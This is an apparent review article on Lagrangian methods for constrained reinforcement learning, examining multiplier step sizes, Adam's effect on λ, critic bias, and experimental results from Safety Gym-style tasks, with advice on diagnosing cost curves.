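Researchers can supply λ with the true cost fairly easily in a simulator by running extra test episodes of the current policy. The policy needs the true future cost of individual actions, which takes much more computation. The simulator would have to return repeatedly to each recorded state, take the chosen action and then follow the current policy. For 1,000 state-action pairs, with 20 repetitions of 500 steps each, a single policy update would take ten million steps, as many as a full training run. In a small problem with a table of states, researchers could calculate these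 costs exactly. In larger tasks, they could save a partly trained agent and continue from that point with each of the four combinations for a few rounds, so that all four start with the same critic and the same bias.

An easier test would be to add known errors. Subtracting 1 from the cost used to update λ should leave the final discounted cost about 1 above the limit. Subtracting 1 from every prediction in the policy update should have no effect if there is no quadratic penalty. Subtracting 1 only from the predictions for dangerous actions should make the violation last longer.

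No published study appears to have run all four combinations, but Hogewind and colleagues tried part of the comparison. Critic bias prevented safe learning when the critic also set λ, so they updated λ from the real, undiscounted cost of episodes and kept the critic for the policy. Their method performed competitively on Safety Gym tasks, which supports the idea that errors do more damage when they reach both updates. But the change also replaced a discounted cost with an undiscounted one, so it did not isolate the effect of bias.

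Wu and colleagues' test without CAL's pessimistic margin does not separate the paths either, because they removed the margin from both the policy and multiplier updates. Removing it from one update at a time would require very little new code and show which path accounts for more of the extra violations.

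## How fast should the multiplier move?

Even if the policy and the multiplier λ both use exact costs, the designer still has to choose how far λ moves after each batch. The convergence proofs require λ to change ever more slowly relative to the policy, whereas Stooke and colleagues want it to respond as soon as cost rises. Spoor and colleagues present both ideas in their account of Lagrangian methods.

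### The final policy or every policy

The two positions are compatible because the proofs concern only the end of training, while the control argument concerns only the policies before then. For example, multiplier step sizes of 10k^(−0.9) and policy step sizes of k^(−0.6) meet all the classical conditions, yet the multiplier's step sizes stay larger for the first 2,150 updates. Spoor and colleagues' entire runs had only 1,750 multiplier updates.

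The conflict arises in short runs with a constant step size η, where a small η prolongs the violation and a large one can cause oscillation. A PID multiplier eases the conflict because, in principle, only its integral term, which accumulates past excess cost, has to change slowly. Under both views, the policy should also adapt quickly.

### What the software does

In common software, the multiplier's learning rate looks far too high to meet the proofs' conditions. SafePO uses a rate of 0.035 for λ and 0.0003 for the policy, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the same two rates in OmniSafe and lists 0.035 as the default for λ. FSRL sets the policy's rate to 0.0005 and uses a PID multiplier with proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1.

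But λ moves only once per batch, while the policy takes many steps on the same data:

| Setup | Policy's learning rate | Multiplier's setting | Policy steps per multiplier update, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe, Tetteh and Fleming | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 12,500 |
| OmniSafe, Spoor and colleagues | 0.0003 | 0.035 | about 400 |
| FSRL, episodes of 1,000 steps | 0.0005 | PID gains | about 156 |

The first figure comes from 40 passes over 20,000 recorded steps in groups of 64. PPO often stops earlier because these implementations end the update once the policy has changed by a set amount. This stopping rule can affect the policy's speed more than its learning rate does.

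Theory also calls for both step sizes to shrink, with the multiplier's shrinking faster. In Tetteh and Fleming's runs, the networks' learning rate instead fell linearly towards zero while the multiplier's stayed constant. Nine tenths of the way through training, the ratio of the multiplier's learning rate to the policy's was therefore ten times its starting value. FSRL keeps both learning rates constant by default.

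### What Adam does to λ

OmniSafe's documentation gives the textbook update, λ + η(J_C − d), but its code passes the excess cost, J_C − d, to an optimizer. SafePO uses Adam, as do Tetteh and Fleming's runs. Adam is a standard optimizer for neural networks that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. The gradient for λ is the excess cost, so with Adam the size of the violation has little effect on the size of the update.

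Two of Tetteh and Fleming's driving runs exceeded the limit by 45 and 150 in the first round, yet λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. The textbook rule would have raised it by about 1.6 in the first run and 5.3 in the second. Across the runs they logged at this rate, λ never moved by more than 0.046 in a round, so it would need at least 43 rounds to rise by 2, however dangerous the policy was.

This changes the earlier accounting bound, which ties the rise in λ to the total excess cost. With Adam, the number of rounds above the limit matters more than how far they exceeded it. A run of a million steps with 20,000 steps per round has only 50 rounds, so λ can rise by at most about 2.3.

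Large violations also shrink Adam's steps for a long time afterward. Suppose the excess is 100 for the first 20 rounds and then stays at 1 for another 100. With Adam's usual settings, the next step is about a fortieth of η, or 0.0009, because the early violations still dominate the average that Adam divides by. The textbook rule would take a step of 0.035. A small violation late in training can therefore persist because of a large one at the beginning.

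### Why the same number can mean different speeds

How fast a multiplier moves depends on the units of cost and on the form of the update. FSRL puts reward and cost advantages on a common scale before combining them, but it updates the multiplier from raw episode costs. If every cost and the limit were ten times as large, the policy would need the same λ, but λ would move ten times as fast. If Adam updated λ, this scaling would hardly affect its speed.

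The effect of a change in λ also depends on its current value. OmniSafe divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, which gives cost a share of λ/(1 + λ) in the policy's objective. Raising λ from 0 to 1 increases this share from zero to 50 percent, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases the share only from 80 to about 83 percent.

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) remove the units by dividing the excess cost by the environment's largest cost budget. Their agent adapts to new tasks with its network weights frozen, and λ changes after every test episode. The step size is the same fraction of the largest permitted λ in all five environments, but they set that maximum separately for each one. They therefore still needed to know roughly how large λ should be, even after normalizing costs.

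Language model training uses similar settings. Safe RLHF fine-tunes a language model with separate learned scores for helpfulness and harm, and a multiplier weighs the two. One training script on Hugging Face sets the multiplier's learning rate to 0.1 and the language model's to 0.00001. It starts λ at 1, caps it at 5 and averages cost over a window of 128 responses. A small change in billions of weights can alter a model's behavior considerably, so the 10,000 to 1 ratio does not by itself mean that λ moves too fast. The cap may matter more, since no learning rate can correct a violation if doing so requires λ to exceed 5.

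### Fast and slow multipliers on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of multiplier updates, with 2,480 training runs. They used 2,000 of these to map the trade-off between reward and cost at fixed multipliers. The other 480 compared three ways of setting λ on four navigation and four running tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten runs per setting. One method fixed λ at the value chosen from this map for the cost limit, one used the plain update, and one used a PID multiplier. Each run lasted 35 million steps.

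These are the average costs over the last 5 percent of training, with costs above the limit in bold:

| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Plain update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 8.5 | 9.1 | **27.5** |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | **25.5** | **25.5** | **30.8** |
| PointButton1 | 10 | **11.4** | 7.8 | **15.6** |
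| PointButton1 | 25 | 14.1 | **26.7** | 24.9 |
| PointPush1 | 10 | **11.9** | 8.9 | **10.7** |
| PointPush1 | 25 | **28.1** | **25.4** | 20.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | 6.3 | 24.5 | **26.6** |
| Hopper | 400 | **428.9** | 357.8 | 347.5 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 3.0 | 22.6 | **29.8** |
| Walker2d | 400 | **410.2** | 381.7 | **417.8** |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 16.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 283.8 | 315.4 | 387.0 |
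| Ant | 25 | 0.5 | **27.8** | 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | **506.3** | 323.5 | 376.7 |

The plain update stayed within the limit except for the four small overruns already mentioned at a limit of 25, while the PID multiplier exceeded the limit in seven of the 16 cases. Among methods whose average cost met the limit, the plain update earned the most reward in seven cases, PID in six and a fixed λ in two. In the remaining case, PointGoal1 at a limit of 25, no method met the limit.

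On PointGoal1 at a limit of 10, the difference between 9.06 for the plain update and 27.47 for PID is far too large to be due to chance. The PID settings probably explain it. Spoor and colleagues set the proportional and integral gains to 0.0001 and the derivative gain to zero, whereas Stooke and colleagues damped their oscillations with a proportional gain of 1 and an integral gain of 0.01. With an excess of 20, the proportional term in Spoor and colleagues' runs adds only 0.002 to λ, so their PID multiplier is in practice a very slow version of the plain one.

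The PID multiplier's slowness matters because λ started at 1.0 and the right value for this task and limit, according to the map, was 4.67. At a steady excess of 20, the textbook rule with η = 0.035 would raise λ that far in six rounds, and Adam in about 105. The PID multiplier would need more than 1,800 rounds, but the runs had only 1,750.

The starting value may also explain some of PID's successes. In four of the six cases where PID did better, the right λ according to the map was between 0.73 and 1.7, so a multiplier that started at 1.0 did not have to move far. PID's three largest overruns relative to the limit came in cases where the right λ was above 2.3.

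The experiment by Spoor and colleagues is good evidence that a multiplier can be too slow even for a run of 35 million steps. It provides little evidence about whether a responsive controller helps because, as they acknowledge, they tested only one PID setting. It also doesn't show which update is safer during training, because the averages exclude the first 95 percent of each run. The settings may not carry over to off-policy methods either. In a preliminary test on one task, SAC gave a different trade-off between reward and cost than PPO did.

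### Violations with a motionless multiplier

With a fixed λ, the average cost exceeded the limit in seven of 16 cases. Lag, overshoot and a poor ratio of step sizes between policy and multiplier cannot explain these violations, because λ never moved. Random variation alone should put about half the results above the limit, since each λ was meant to bring the average cost exactly to it.

The distance from the limit is more informative. At a limit of 25, the fixed multipliers gave average costs of 0.5 to 6.3 on the four running tasks, and at a limit of 400 they gave 284 to 506. Spoor and colleagues attribute such misses to the smoothing they applied when they drew the map. At the limit of 400, costs also varied more across runs with a fixed λ, with standard deviations of 199 to 428, compared with 35 to 191 for the plain update.

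A moving multiplier can reduce this variation because it responds to each run separately. Its value λ rises in a run that finds a high-cost policy and falls in one that becomes too cautious. With a fixed λ, the variation is worst where reward rises almost in proportion to cost, because many different costs then give nearly the same value of the Lagrangian. In PointButton1, for example, the slope of the trade-off was fairly constant, and the fixed λ for a limit of 25 gave a cost of 14.1.

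These runs cannot measure the effect of critic bias either. Spoor and colleagues chose each λ from the measured costs of trained policies, so if a critic had consistently underestimated cost, they would have chosen a larger λ. The runs do show that knowing a good average multiplier in advance does not reliably keep an individual policy within the limit.

### Doubling the step size

Tetteh and Fleming varied the multiplier's step size directly, although they were mainly studying something else. They trained a simulated race car on a track with 200 barriers and added a reward for apparently safe driving, using a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a written description. The model also contributed a term to the multiplier's update, but this changed λ by at most 0.00036 in any run and can be ignored here.

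The cost limit was 25, and each setting had three training runs of 50 rounds. At the default multiplier rate of 0.035, the final cost averaged between 40.2 and 41.4 in the three groups of the main comparison. At 0.07, it averaged 33.0, 20.1 and 29.8. A faster multiplier seems to have lowered the final cost, as one would expect when λ has only 50 rounds to rise.

However, the groups also differed in other ways, such as how often the model scored images. In the two most similar groups, the model scored every fourth image and the added term was the same. Their final costs were 41.4 at the default rate and 29.8 at the doubled rate. That difference of 11.6 may still be chance, because another group at the default rate, which differed from the first only in the negligible term, had a cost of 27.5, almost 14 lower. No trained policy tested on this track completed any of its seven stages, so a lower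 cost can also mean that the car drove less.

They also varied the cost limit at the default rate, with one run each at limits of 15 and 35. Over the last ten rounds, cost averaged 42.5 at the limit of 15, 43.8 at 25 and 46.5 at 35. Lowering the limit from 35 to 15 thus reduced cost by only 4. A plausible explanation is that, with Adam, λ rises at nearly the same speed under all three limits while cost is above them all.

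Two further groups of runs come close to testing the effect of the policy's speed. Both used ordinary PPO-Lagrangian with the same multiplier rate, but one made ten passes over each batch and the other made forty. The final training cost averaged 55.8 with ten passes and 20.9 with forty. We would expect this if the policy with ten passes changed too slowly to keep up with λ, but more passes also train the critics better. The first group had three runs, with costs from 20 to 104, and the second had only two, with different random seeds. Repeating this comparison with ten matched runs per group would take little compute and would separate the effects of policy speed and multiplier speed much better than the existing data.

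### Reading a cost curve

A cost curve is much easier to interpret with the curve of λ beside it:

| Cost | λ | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Swings around the limit | Swings too, peaking later | Multiplier too fast for the policy, or repeated forgetting |
| Above the limit, falling slowly | Still rising | Multiplier too slow, or a critic that detects only part of the danger |
| Steady above the limit | Steady | A cap on λ, or a multiplier that responds to a different cost figure |
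| Steady above the limit | Still rising | A policy that cannot find a safer alternative, or has almost stopped learning |

If the cost swings, changing the multiplier's step size and checking whether the cycles change length can help show whether the cause is a fast multiplier or forgetting. Averaging over several runs can hide swings, as it did for Moskovitz and colleagues' walker. Smoothing can hide them too. In Tetteh and Fleming's runs, OmniSafe logged the cost as an average over 100 episodes, which covers five rounds of training on their race track.

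When cost falls slowly and λ, updated with Adam, climbs in a nearly straight line at about η per round, λ's learning rate is limiting the decline, and a higher rate or starting value should shorten the violation. If λ is already far above the value that worked in similar runs, the critic is a more likely cause. FSRL's default PID settings can also produce a slow decline. At a steady excess of 20, the proportional term adds 1 to λ immediately, but the integral term takes 100 rounds to add the same amount. If the policy needs λ = 1 to meet the limit, cost stays above the limit until the integral term reaches 1, although the excess shrinks along the way.

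A cost that stays steadily above the limit needs a different remedy. An uncapped multiplier that accumulates measured excess cost keeps rising while that excess is positive, though Adam may make the rise very slow after a large early violation. If the multiplier stays level, its updates probably use a different cost from the one plotted. That cost may come from a biased critic, or the plot may show test episodes in which the policy always takes its most probable action, while the updates use training episodes with random exploration. Logging the number used in each multiplier update next to the undiscounted cost of fresh episodes from the same policy would reveal the mismatch.

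If λ keeps rising and cost does not fall, a faster multiplier is unlikely to help. A useful test is to save the policy, restore its original learning rate and continue training with λ held at its current value. If cost then falls, the policy had been learning too slowly. If cost stays the same, the policy may be stuck in high-cost behavior, or the critic may be rating dangerous actions as safe.
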